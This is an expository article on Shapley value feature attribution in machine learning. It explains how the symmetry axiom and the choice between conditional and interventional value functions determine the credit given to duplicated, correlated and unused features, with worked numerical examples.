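# Duplicated and Redundant Features in Shapley Value Attribution: How the Symmetry Axiom Splits Credit

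## Shapley values and the symmetry axiom

Shapley values divide a total among the parties that produced it together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve jointly. Machine-learning researchers later adopted them to explain predictions, treating a model's input features as the players and its prediction as the total. Each feature receives a positive or negative number as its credit.

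Datasets often record the same quantity twice. A patient dataset, for example, may list height in centimetres in one column and in inches in another. A model trained on this data can rely on either column or on a mixture of the two, but anyone explaining its predictions must still assign each column a score. Under Shapley's rule, those scores depend largely on the symmetry axiom and on the choice of how to model an absent feature.

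### Players, coalitions and orders

A game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v. A coalition is any subset S of the players, including the empty one, and the value function attaches a number v(S) to each coalition. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S, in the definition that Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, is the extra value that i brings by joining:

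v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Suppose the players join one at a time. Each step starts from the value where the previous step ended, so the marginal contributions along the way always add up to v(N) − v(∅). How much each player gets, though, depends on who was already there. Shapley's remedy is to average over all n! possible orders. Writing P(i, π) for the set of players who come before i in the order π, the Shapley value of player i is

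φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders π of [ v(P(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(P(i, π)) ]

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a small medical model that can be treated as a two-player game, with fever and cough as the players. The model outputs a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, let v(S) be the average output over all patients who have the symptoms in S. Then v(∅) = 20, v({fever}) = 40, v({cough}) = 40, and v({fever, cough}) = 80.

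| Order of joining | Fever | Cough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever, then cough | 20 | 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

The symptom added second always gets more credit, because the model's output rises sharply only when both are present. Averaging over the two orders removes that advantage. Each symptom gets a credit of 30, and the two credits add up to the whole rise from 20 to 80.

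A second version of the model adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. The average output is now 25 and the patient's output 90, with v({fever}) = 45 and v({cough}) = 50. If fever is added first, it gets 20 and cough gets 45; if cough is added first, it gets 25 and fever gets 40. The averages are 30 for fever and 35 for cough.

Listing every order soon becomes wasteful. A player's marginal contribution depends on which players came earlier and not on the sequence in which they came, and exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the orders put the members of S before i and everyone else after. Grouping those orders together gives an equivalent formula:

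φᵢ(v) = Σ over coalitions S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*Cooperative Games Lecture 7* (Airiau) applies the weights to a three-player game. Single players earn nothing, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 90, 80 and 70, and all three players together earn 120. A player's marginal contribution has weight 1/3 when the player joins the empty coalition, 1/6 when the player joins each single player and 1/3 when the player joins the other two. Player 1 receives 0/3 + 90/6 + 80/6 + 50/3 = 45. The same calculation gives 40 for player 2 and 35 for player 3.

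This version has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each player, which is far fewer than n! but still doubles with every added feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, one can sample orders at random and average the marginal contributions.

### The four axioms

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every game. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states them for games with v(∅) = 0. This assumption loses no generality, since subtracting v(∅) from every v(S) leaves all the marginal contributions unchanged.

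- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N), or to v(N) − v(∅) if the empty coalition has a value of its own.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: if a game v + w pays each coalition the sum of what v and w pay it, then φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

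Sources group these axioms differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original list as three axioms. That list combines the null-player condition with efficiency, and under its symmetry axiom, renumbering the players renumbers their credits in the same way. The symmetry axiom above follows from this one. If i and j are interchangeable, swapping their names leaves the game unchanged, so the swap must also leave the credits unchanged, and the two credits must therefore be equal.

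Averaging over orders satisfies the axiom because we can pair each order with the one in which i and j trade places. If i comes before j in the first order, its marginal contribution there equals that of j in the second, because v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}). If i comes after j, the two contributions are v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) and v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}), which are equal for the same reason. The averages for i and j are therefore equal.

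The condition in the symmetry axiom depends only on the values v(S). Fever and cough are symmetric players in the first medical model because v({fever}) = v({cough}), but the extra 10 points for cough break the symmetry in the second. The meaning of the columns and their appearance in the table matter only through their effect on v.

### Where symmetry does its work

The symmetry axiom requires interchangeable players to receive equal credit. Together with the other three axioms, it determines every player's credit in every game. The standard proof uses a simple kind of game called a unanimity game.

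For a nonempty set T of players, the unanimity game u_T pays 1 to any coalition that includes all of T and 0 to every other coalition. A player outside T never changes the payoff, so that player receives 0 by the null-player axiom. If a coalition contains neither of two members i and j of T, adding only one of them leaves the other missing, so the payoff is 0 whichever is added. The two are therefore symmetric and must receive equal credit. This holds for every pair in T, and efficiency requires the credits to add up to 1, so each member of T receives 1/|T|. If the game pays c instead of 1, where c may be positive or negative, the same argument gives each member c/|T|.

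Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such pieces, v = Σ c_T · u_T, with exactly one choice of the coefficients c_T. Airiau's proof is short. There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, as many as there are nonempty coalitions whose values one can choose freely, so it is enough to show that none of them is redundant. Suppose some combination with nonzero coefficients came out as 0 for every coalition. Take a smallest set T with a nonzero coefficient and evaluate the combination on T itself. Of the games with nonzero coefficients, only u_T pays anything there, so the result is c_T, which is not 0. That is a contradiction. Additivity then carries the equal split over to the whole game:

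φᵢ(v) = Σ over sets T containing i of c_T / |T|

For the patient with fever and cough, after subtracting 20 from every value, the pieces are 20 for fever, 20 for cough and 20 for the pair. Each symptom gets its own 20 plus half of the joint 20, for a credit of 30. In the second model the pieces are 20, 25 and 20, and the credits are again 30 and 35. Pieces can also be negative. Airiau's three-player game has pieces of 90, 80 and 70 for the pairs and −120 for the trio, so player 1 receives half of 90, half of 80 and a third of −120, which is 45 + 40 − 40 = 45.

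Without the symmetry axiom, many rules are possible. Lee and colleagues describe a family of them, the random-order values, which average marginal contributions over orders drawn from any probability distribution. They all satisfy efficiency, null player and additivity. In the unanimity game on a coalition T, the whole payoff of 1 goes to whichever member of T arrives last, so each member's credit is its probability of arriving after all the others in T. If only one order is possible, the last member of T in that order gets all the credit. If all n! orders are equally likely, each member gets 1/|T|. Symmetry requires this equal split, while the other axioms allow any division of the 1 within T.

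Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people find an equal split natural. They showed the first medical model to 34 participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the rise from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. Fewer participants favoured fever, on which the tree splits first, and fewer still favoured cough. The sample was small, and the two symptoms plainly played the same part in the task.

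### From a model to a game

Applying Shapley values to a trained model f requires a value v(S) for every set S of features. Most models accept only complete rows, so the analyst must choose how to handle the features outside S. Let x be the row whose prediction is being explained, x_S the values of its features in S, and X a random row of data.

The conditional value function is the expected prediction given the known features, with the unknown ones drawn in keeping with them:

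v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional value function also holds the known features at their values in x, but it draws the others from background data without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Both functions give f(x) when all features are known. When none are known, both give the average prediction, provided the background data follow the same distribution as X. The credits therefore add up to f(x) minus the average prediction. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree when the features are independent, as fever and cough are in the medical example. When the features are dependent, the functions generally define different games and so produce different Shapley values.

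*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much the results can differ. In its example, a moving company scores applicants on two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. In the company's data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are neither male nor good lifters. One model recommends every man and ignores lifting. Its average output is 0.9 and its output for a man who lifts well is 1, so the two features divide a difference of 0.1.

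Under the conditional value function, v({male}) = 1, and v({good lifter}) = 1 because every good lifter in the data is a man. The two features are therefore symmetric players and receive 0.05 each. Under the interventional function, knowing that the applicant lifts well doesn't affect the sex drawn from the background data, so v({good lifter}) stays at 0.9. Lifting is then a null player with a credit of 0, and being male receives the full 0.10. A second model recommends only men who lift well. Its average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide for the same applicant.

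| Model | Value function | Male | Good lifter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends all men | Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Recommends all men | Interventional | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Recommends men who lift well | Conditional | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Recommends men who lift well | Interventional | 0.050 | 0.450 |

The second model treats its two inputs exactly alike, yet they are not symmetric players in either game. Good lifters are rarer than men in the data, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected score more than learning that the applicant is a man. The axiom concerns symmetry in v, which is separate from symmetry in the formula of f. This distinction also applies to copied columns. A copy is always symmetric with its original under the conditional function, but under the interventional function their symmetry depends on how the model uses them.

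### What the common software estimates

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and defined SHAP values with the conditional value function. In practice, people compute most SHAP values with two families of algorithms, not all of which estimate that function.

KernelSHAP works with any model. It treats each coalition as one data point in a linear regression, with a 1 for every known feature, a 0 for every unknown one, and v(S) as the target. The fitted coefficients are the credits. A coalition of size s has the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the credits to satisfy efficiency. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it includes all coalitions,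 but with many features KernelSHAP uses only a sample of them. To obtain v(S), KernelSHAP draws values for the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, so it estimates the interventional value function, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

TreeSHAP is a much faster method for decision trees and sums of trees. The original form, path-dependent TreeSHAP, estimates the conditional value function from counts stored in the tree. It follows the branch that the row x would take when a split uses a known feature, and otherwise follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. A second form, interventional TreeSHAP, estimates the interventional value function using a background dataset instead of those counts. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that the path-dependent form explained a model of 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

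### From one prediction to a global score

All the credits so far belong to a single row. To rank features for a whole dataset, analysts usually take the mean absolute value. For feature i and a dataset of m rows,

global score of i = (1/m) · Σ over rows x of |φᵢ(x)|

The absolute value matters because credits for different rows can cancel. In the first medical model, fever's credit is 30 for a patient with both symptoms, 10 for one with fever only, −30 for one with cough only and −10 for one with neither. These average to 0, although the model uses fever. The mean absolute value is 20 for both fever and cough. In the second model, which adds 10 points for cough, fever stays at 20 and cough rises to 25.

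## When a copied column is a symmetric player

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ when the second column is an exact copy of the first. Each column is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, so the average prediction is 1/2. For a row with a 1 in both columns, the prediction is 1, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the two features.

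| Known columns | Conditional v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Original only | 1 | 1 |
| Copy only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional value function, the copy gives the same information as the original. The two columns are therefore symmetric players and receive 1/4 each, although the model does not use the copy. Under the interventional value function, a 1 in the copy has no effect on the value drawn for the original. The copy is a null player and receives 0, and the original receives 1/2.

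The even split in the conditional game doesn't depend on this particular model. If two columns always agree, "X₁ = x₁" and "X₂ = x₂" pick out the same rows of data, so for every coalition S that contains neither column,

E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S, X₁ = x₁ ] = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S, X₂ = x₂ ]

whatever f is. The same holds for height in centimetres and height in inches, since each value fixes the other. In the interventional game the comparison is between the average of f with x₁ held fixed and the average with x₂ held fixed. For exact copies these averages agree if swapping the two inputs never changes the output, as in f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. For most other models they differ.

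Sparse data can make unrelated columns behave like copies. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) estimate the conditional value function by averaging the model's output over the training rows that match the known features. If every value in a row is unique to that row, any single feature identifies it, so every nonempty coalition has the same value as the full prediction and all features receive equal credit. In one of their examples, the model is f = y², and the row's values, x = 5 and y = 5, occur nowhere else in the data. The prediction is 25 and the average prediction is about 2.5, so x receives a credit of about 11.25 even though the model ignores it. Averaging over nearby rows reduces the effect, but in their tests the credits changed with the width of the neighbourhood.

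### Models that agree on every row

Now let the model be f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ with a + b = 1, and keep the second column an exact copy. Every model in this family outputs x₁ on every row that the data can contain, so no test on real rows can tell them apart. For a linear model the interventional credits are a(x₁ − μ) and b(x₂ − μ), where μ is the average of the column. The conditional credits are always (x₁ − μ)/2 each. For a row one unit above average:

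| a | b | Interventional credits | Conditional credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 5 | −4 | 5 and −4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last model satisfies the efficiency axiom, since 5 − 4 = 1. But the global scores, which average absolute values, are five and four times the score the column would have had without its copy. A ranking would show two powerful features with opposite effects. The 5 comes from artificial rows in which the first column is one unit above average and its copy is at the average, which never occur in the data because the two columns are identical.

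*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one. Opposite signs alone don't prove that large weights are cancelling, because one of two imperfectly correlated features can be above its average while the other is below. The paper also describes dropping the lower-ranked feature of each correlated pair, unless it was among the ten most important. Removing one of these top-ten features often made the model worse, so they can't all have been full copies of their partners.

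### How training chooses the split

The data determine the sum a + b but not how it is divided between a and b. That division depends on the penalty in the training objective, how the algorithm breaks ties, or chance.

Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to a² + b², where a and b are the coefficients of the two copies. For a fixed sum c, this equals c²/2 + (a − b)²/2, which is smallest when a = b. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* gives the usual rule that k identical predictors each get 1/k of the coefficient that one of them would get alone, and *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* repeats it. The rule is exact only in the limit of a weak penalty. Spreading a weight over several columns lowers its penalty, so the total shrinks less than it would in one column. If the penalty shrinks a single column's coefficient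 from 1 to 0.5, two copies under the same penalty get 1/3 each, rather than the 1/4 given by the rule. The split is even at any positive penalty, so the interventional credits of exact copies match the conditional ones.

The lasso penalizes |a| + |b| instead. This rules out a = 5 and b = −4, which has a penalty of 9, but every split with no negative weight has the same penalty of 1, so the choice among them depends on the solver. A solver that starts at zero and updates one coefficient at a time gives all the weight to the copy it updates first. For features that are correlated but not identical, *Modelling of the breadth of expression from promoter architectures* describes the lasso as tending to promote one variable of a group and discard the others. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated seven predictors, four of them with pairwise correlations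 of 0.8, and found that lasso-type methods can select a random subset of the four. With few events in the data, the median C-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks cases above non-cases, was 0.868 for the lasso and 0.872 for ridge. Two models can therefore predict almost equally well and still give a feature very different interventional credit.

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this favours whichever correlated feature the first tree uses. Splitting on that feature removes part of the shared signal, and the remainder is slightly easier to fit with the same feature again. They tested this with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, on five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. The largest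 feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily with the number of trees in a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged the credits of independently trained models with the same total number of trees. On a breast cancer dataset, averaging over a varied set of models raised the stability of the ranking across repeated runs from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 means perfect agreement.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), by the same three researchers, quantifies the imbalance. In an idealized model of boosting, where a feature's credit is proportional to its number of splits, the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. The ratio is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Real trees capture only part of the signal at each step, which weakens the effect. In random forests, the trees don't depend on one another,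 so the credit evens out as more trees are added.

Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio for the lasso at any positive correlation, which is too strong as a general rule. If two features contribute equally and their correlation is below 1, the lasso has a single best solution once the sample is large enough for noise not to matter. Swapping the features leaves the problem unchanged, so this solution must weight them equally. Their broader finding that retraining a model can change its feature rankings is better supported, since this happened in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

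### Credit from rows that never occur

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, turn the a + b = 1 example into a general result. They ask whether two models with nearly equal predictions on the data must have nearly equal credits. For the conditional value function the answer is yes. For any two models f and g, the Shapley values satisfy

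Σ over features i of E[ (φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g))² ] ≤ E[ (f(X) − g(X))² ]

so the credits, taken together, can't differ by more than the predictions do.

For the interventional function, this can fail in two ways. First, the credits may be ill-defined, meaning that models with identical predictions on all possible data get different credits. For example, with the 0/1 column and its copy, f could equal 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 0 otherwise. That combination never occurs, so f is always 0 on the data. But for the row with two 1s, v({x₁}) = 1/2, because half of the background rows have a 0 in the copy. The other three coalitions have value 0. The credits are therefore 1/4 for x₁ and −1/4 for x₂, while a model that is 0 everywhere gives both columns 0.

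Where the credits are well-defined, they may still be unbounded. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the same standard normal signal, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.01, and f = 10(x₁ − x₂). The signal cancels, so the output has a standard deviation of only 0.14, but the interventional credits, 10x₁ and −10x₂, have standard deviations of about 10. By shrinking the noise and raising the multiplier at a suitable rate, Miroshnikov and colleagues make the output vanish while the credits grow without limit. Their theorem gives a condition for this, which is roughly that some combinations of values are common when the two features are drawn separately but extremely rare when they are drawn together.

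These failures depend on comparing the models only on real data. Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that interventional credits are stable if the comparison includes the recombined rows that the value function uses. Two models that disagree on those rows are different functions, and the credits reflect the difference. A developer may want to know about that difference, but it is awkward for a lender in the United States, which must give reasons when it refuses a loan, because retraining the model could change the reasons while changing almost no decisions.

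### Partial correlation

Most redundant columns are only partly redundant. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal features with correlation ρ, and let f = x₁ as before. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, show that for a linear model the conditional value of a coalition is the model's output with each unknown feature replaced by its expected value given the known ones. Here the expected value of x₁ given x₂ is ρx₂, so

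v(∅) = 0, v({x₁}) = x₁, v({x₂}) = ρx₂, v({x₁, x₂}) = x₁

If x₂ joins first, it contributes ρx₂ and x₁ contributes the remaining x₁ − ρx₂. If x₁ joins first, it contributes x₁ and leaves nothing for x₂. Averaging the two orders gives

φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2 and φ₂ = ρx₂/2

The interventional credits are x₁ and 0 at every correlation. The table gives the conditional credits for a row with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the global scores over the whole distribution. The global scores are √(2/π) times the standard deviations √(1 − 3ρ²/4) and |ρ|/2.

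| ρ | φ₁ at (1, 1) | φ₂ at (1, 1) | Global score of x₁ | Global score of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The credit for the unread feature, x₂, grows in proportion to its correlation with x₁, with no threshold at which it becomes a copy. Below ρ = 1, the two features are symmetric only in rows where x₁ equals ρx₂. At ρ = 0.8, the row (0.8, 1) gives each of them 0.4. The row (0, 1) gives −0.4 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂, although the prediction is average, because knowing x₂ alone raises the expected output and then learning x₁ returns it to the average.

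For a model that reads both features, f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, the same steps give

φ₁ = a·x₁ + (ρ/2)(b·x₁ − a·x₂) and φ₂ = b·x₂ + (ρ/2)(a·x₂ − b·x₁)

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulated a model with weights of 1, 2 and 3 and explained the row (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the credits were 1, 2 and 3. Correlation between the last two features brought their credits closer together, and the formula gives 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. When the weights are large and have opposite signs, the credits become nearly equal only at very high correlation. With a = 5 and b = −4, the credits for the row (1, 1) are 2.75 and −1.75 at ρ = 0.5, 0.95 and 0.05 at ρ = 0.9, and 0.545 and 0.455 at ρ = 0.99.

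### Should an unused proxy receive credit?

Opponents of the conditional function hold that a feature the model doesn't use should receive no credit. Merrick and Taly object that, for the moving company that recommends every man, the equal conditional credits hide the model's reliance on sex alone. Sundararajan and Najmi raise the opposite worry. An auditor who has forbidden the use of some feature might find that it has conditional credit and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They also trained a lasso model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven all received conditional credit.

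Supporters of the conditional function accept nearly the same principle. Aas and colleagues call it a "natural requirement" that a feature with no influence on the prediction should get zero. They can accept this and still support the conditional function because the null-player axiom concerns a feature's effect on v(S). In the conditional game, a proxy that the model doesn't read changes v(S), so it isn't a null player and the axiom doesn't apply to it. Janzing and colleagues recognize this, but answer that what matters is whether the model f depends on the feature.

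Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = x₁ + x₂ with independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 with probability 0.9 and x₂ is 2 with probability 0.5, then in the row (2, 2), x₁ gets a credit of 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.5. They count this as a failure of symmetry because the function is symmetric in its inputs and the two values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that symmetry still holds because it applies to the players in the game, and these differ: v({x₁}) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, while v({x₂}) = 1.9 + 2 = 3.9. They also find the unequal credits reasonable, since x₂ is farther from its average and so explains more of the output's deviation from its average.

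The reply is sound, but a defender of the conditional function can say the same about null players. Shapley's axioms can't settle which value function to use, because both games satisfy all of them, so we have to argue for one on other grounds.

Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument that separates a person's real attributes from the numbers fed into the program. The inputs cause the output, however the real attributes affect one another. To measure the effect of one input, one should therefore set its value and draw the others as before, regardless of that value. This yields the interventional function and requires no causal knowledge about the people in the data. Aas and colleagues instead seek the best guess at the prediction when only some features are known, which under squared error is the conditional expectation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning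 with Shapley Values* (2025) describes this contrast as one between a model's dependence on the information a feature carries and its algebraic dependence on the feature. An exact copy of a feature carries all of its information but may have no algebraic role in the model.

*shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, objects that the interventional function evaluates models at implausible combinations of features, where their output has little practical relevance. The a = 5, b = −4 model illustrates the problem. One can reply on causal grounds that a program accepts any two numbers, but that doesn't show that anyone should care about the result. People may still find such credits easier to follow, though a clear explanation can be misleading. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest marks for clarity to a variant that draws every absent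 feature independently, which produces even more impossible rows.

Each side's experiments take its own definition of credit as correct, so they don't show which definition is better. Aas and colleagues measured error against the true conditional Shapley values, which shows that their method estimates those values better than KernelSHAP does. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct credit to be a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional credit by definition.

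Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and tested one case for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by credit, and set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much faster. This test also favours the interventional ranking, because in a linear model a feature's interventional credit is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The test is fair for someone who can change one input at a time, but real applicants often can't, since a change in one part of their finances tends to affect others.

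In the second case, the rankings can be checked against a known answer. Chen and colleagues took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They wanted to recover those 40 genes, and the model was only a means of finding them. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by global score. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking, because it gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But interventional credits did about as well with an elastic net in place of the lasso. An elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties and spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

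Conditional credit has also been suggested as a way to look for bias. In a model of five-year mortality that excluded body mass index, the index still received credit because it correlates with waist size and other features that the model did use. The same could happen with a protected attribute that a lender has removed. Such credit is a useful warning, but it can't identify the input responsible. For a column and its exact copy, f = x₁ and f = x₂ have identical conditional credits, so the credits can't show which column the model uses. Interventional credits differ between these two models, but they don't show that both models make the same decision about every real person.

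Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a third rule, Baseline Shapley, which replaces every absent feature with its value in one chosen reference row. A feature the model doesn't use always gets 0 credit. With exact copies and a reference value of 0, the credits are a·x₁ and b·x₂, so they follow the weights as interventional credits do. Because several rules exist, Sarpong and Commey advise anyone who publishes Shapley values to state which value function they used.

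### When does a duplicate get almost nothing?

*The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (Kumar and Singh, 2026) proposes a way for companies to decide whether a new dataset is worth buying. One of its measures relies on the claim that a feature duplicating existing information "receives a near-zero Shapley value" in a model trained on the old and new features together. If this were generally true, an analyst could use SHAP values to detect redundancy.

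Under the conditional value function, an exact copy receives the same credit as its original, so it gets almost none only when the original does. Under the interventional value function, the copy's credit depends on how the model was trained. If a lasso or boosted model relies mainly on the original, the copy gets little or no credit, and if it relies mainly on the copy, the original gets little or no credit. Ridge regression gives both columns the same credit.

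Their own case study, on credit-card fraud, doesn't support the claim. Of five candidate datasets, A consists entirely of features the company already has, and C contains new information. The measure averages the absolute Shapley values of a dataset's features and divides by the largest score of any feature in the model. A scored 0.257, second to C's 0.291, and the other three scored between 0.033 and 0.198. If the duplicates entered the logistic regression as extra columns, a ridge penalty, which is the default in common software, would explain A's high score. If the program merged them with the originals, A's score is the score of five useful features the company already had.

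A second calculation in the same study does give the redundant dataset no credit. Its players are the five candidate datasets, and the value of a coalition is the accuracy of a model trained on it. Every coalition also includes the company's existing features, so Dataset A never joins before its originals. Its marginal contribution is therefore always zero, and its Shapley value is 0.0000. In the ordinary feature game, a copy joins before its original in half of the orders, and under the conditional function it receives credit in those orders.

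## What a copy does to the credit of other features

Under the conditional value function, a column and its copy receive equal credit. Adding the copy can also change the credit of a feature unrelated to both, because it changes how often that feature joins the coalition early or late. Kumar and colleagues calculate this effect for a model with two features, A and B, and a third column, C, that always equals B.

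### From two features to three

Write Δ(A, S) for the marginal contribution of A to the coalition S. With only two players, each joins first in half of the orders:

φ(A) = ½ · Δ(A, ∅) + ½ · Δ(A, {B})

φ(B) = ½ · Δ(B, ∅) + ½ · Δ(B, {A})

Now suppose C joins the game. Because C always equals B, v({B}) = v({C}) = v({B, C}) and v({A, B}) = v({A, C}) = v({A, B, C}). Whichever of B and C joins later therefore contributes nothing.

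| Order of joining | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | Δ(A, ∅) | Δ(B, {A}) | 0 |
| A, C, B | Δ(A, ∅) | 0 | Δ(B, {A}) |
| B, A, C | Δ(A, {B}) | Δ(B, ∅) | 0 |
| B, C, A | Δ(A, {B}) | Δ(B, ∅) | 0 |
| C, A, B | Δ(A, {B}) | 0 | Δ(B, ∅) |
| C, B, A | Δ(A, {B}) | 0 | Δ(B, ∅) |

Averaging each column gives

φ(A) = ⅓ · Δ(A, ∅) + ⅔ · Δ(A, {B})

φ(B) = φ(C) = ⅓ · Δ(B, ∅) + ⅙ · Δ(B, {A})

A now joins first in a third of the orders instead of half. The credits of B and C add up to ⅔ · Δ(B, ∅) + ⅓ · Δ(B, {A}), which generally differs from B's credit without the copy.

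A copied feature can change the credit given to other features without changing any predictions. Kumar and colleagues start from a model f(A, B, C), where C is a copy of B, and define f′(A, B) = f(A, B, B), which gives the same output on every row of data. The two functions still produce different credits for A and B, because C counts as a player only in the explanation of f.

The size of the change depends on how A and B interact. Let

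I = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

The interaction I between A and B is how much more A contributes after B than it does alone, which is also how much more B contributes after A than it does alone. Adding C, a copy of B, raises A's credit by I/6, so B and C together receive I/6 less than B did alone.

The same argument covers any number of copies. Suppose the data contain k versions of B, meaning the original and k − 1 copies. A comes before all of them in 1/(k + 1) of the orders, so

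φ(A) = 1/(k + 1) · Δ(A, ∅) + k/(k + 1) · Δ(A, {B})

total for B = k/(k + 1) · Δ(B, ∅) + 1/(k + 1) · Δ(B, {A})

and each version receives 1/k of the total. As k grows, some version of B almost always joins before A. A's credit approaches Δ(A, {B}), and the total for B approaches Δ(B, ∅), as if B always went first. The first copy alone produces a third of that whole shift.

### Complements lose and substitutes gain

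Three small models show the possible directions. In each of them A and B are independent.

The first model's output is a sum. In the row being explained, A contributes 4 and B contributes 6, with no interaction between them, so I = 0. Adding C, a copy of B, gives A, B and C credits of 4, 3 and 3. B and C together still receive 6, but A now ranks first instead of second. No symmetric and efficient rule could keep A at 4 and B at 6, because C would also have to receive 6 and the credits would sum to 16 instead of 10.

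The second model is f = A AND B, which outputs 1 only when both features are 1. Each feature is 1 with probability 0.1, and the row to be explained is (1, 1). Then v(∅) = 0.01, v({A}) = v({B}) = 0.1 and v({A, B}) = 1, so I = 0.81. The third model, f = A OR B, uses the same probabilities and row. Here v(∅) = 0.19 and every other coalition has value 1, so I = −0.81.

| Versions of B | Sum: A / each B / total B | AND: A / each B / total B | OR: A / each B / total B |
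| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 / 6 / 6 | 0.495 / 0.495 / 0.495 | 0.405 / 0.405 / 0.405 |
| 2 | 4 / 3 / 6 | 0.63 / 0.18 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.27 / 0.54 |
| 5 | 4 / 1.2 / 6 | 0.765 / 0.045 / 0.225 | 0.135 / 0.135 / 0.675 |
| Limit | 4 / 0 / 6 | 0.9 / 0 / 0.09 | 0 / 0 / 0.81 |

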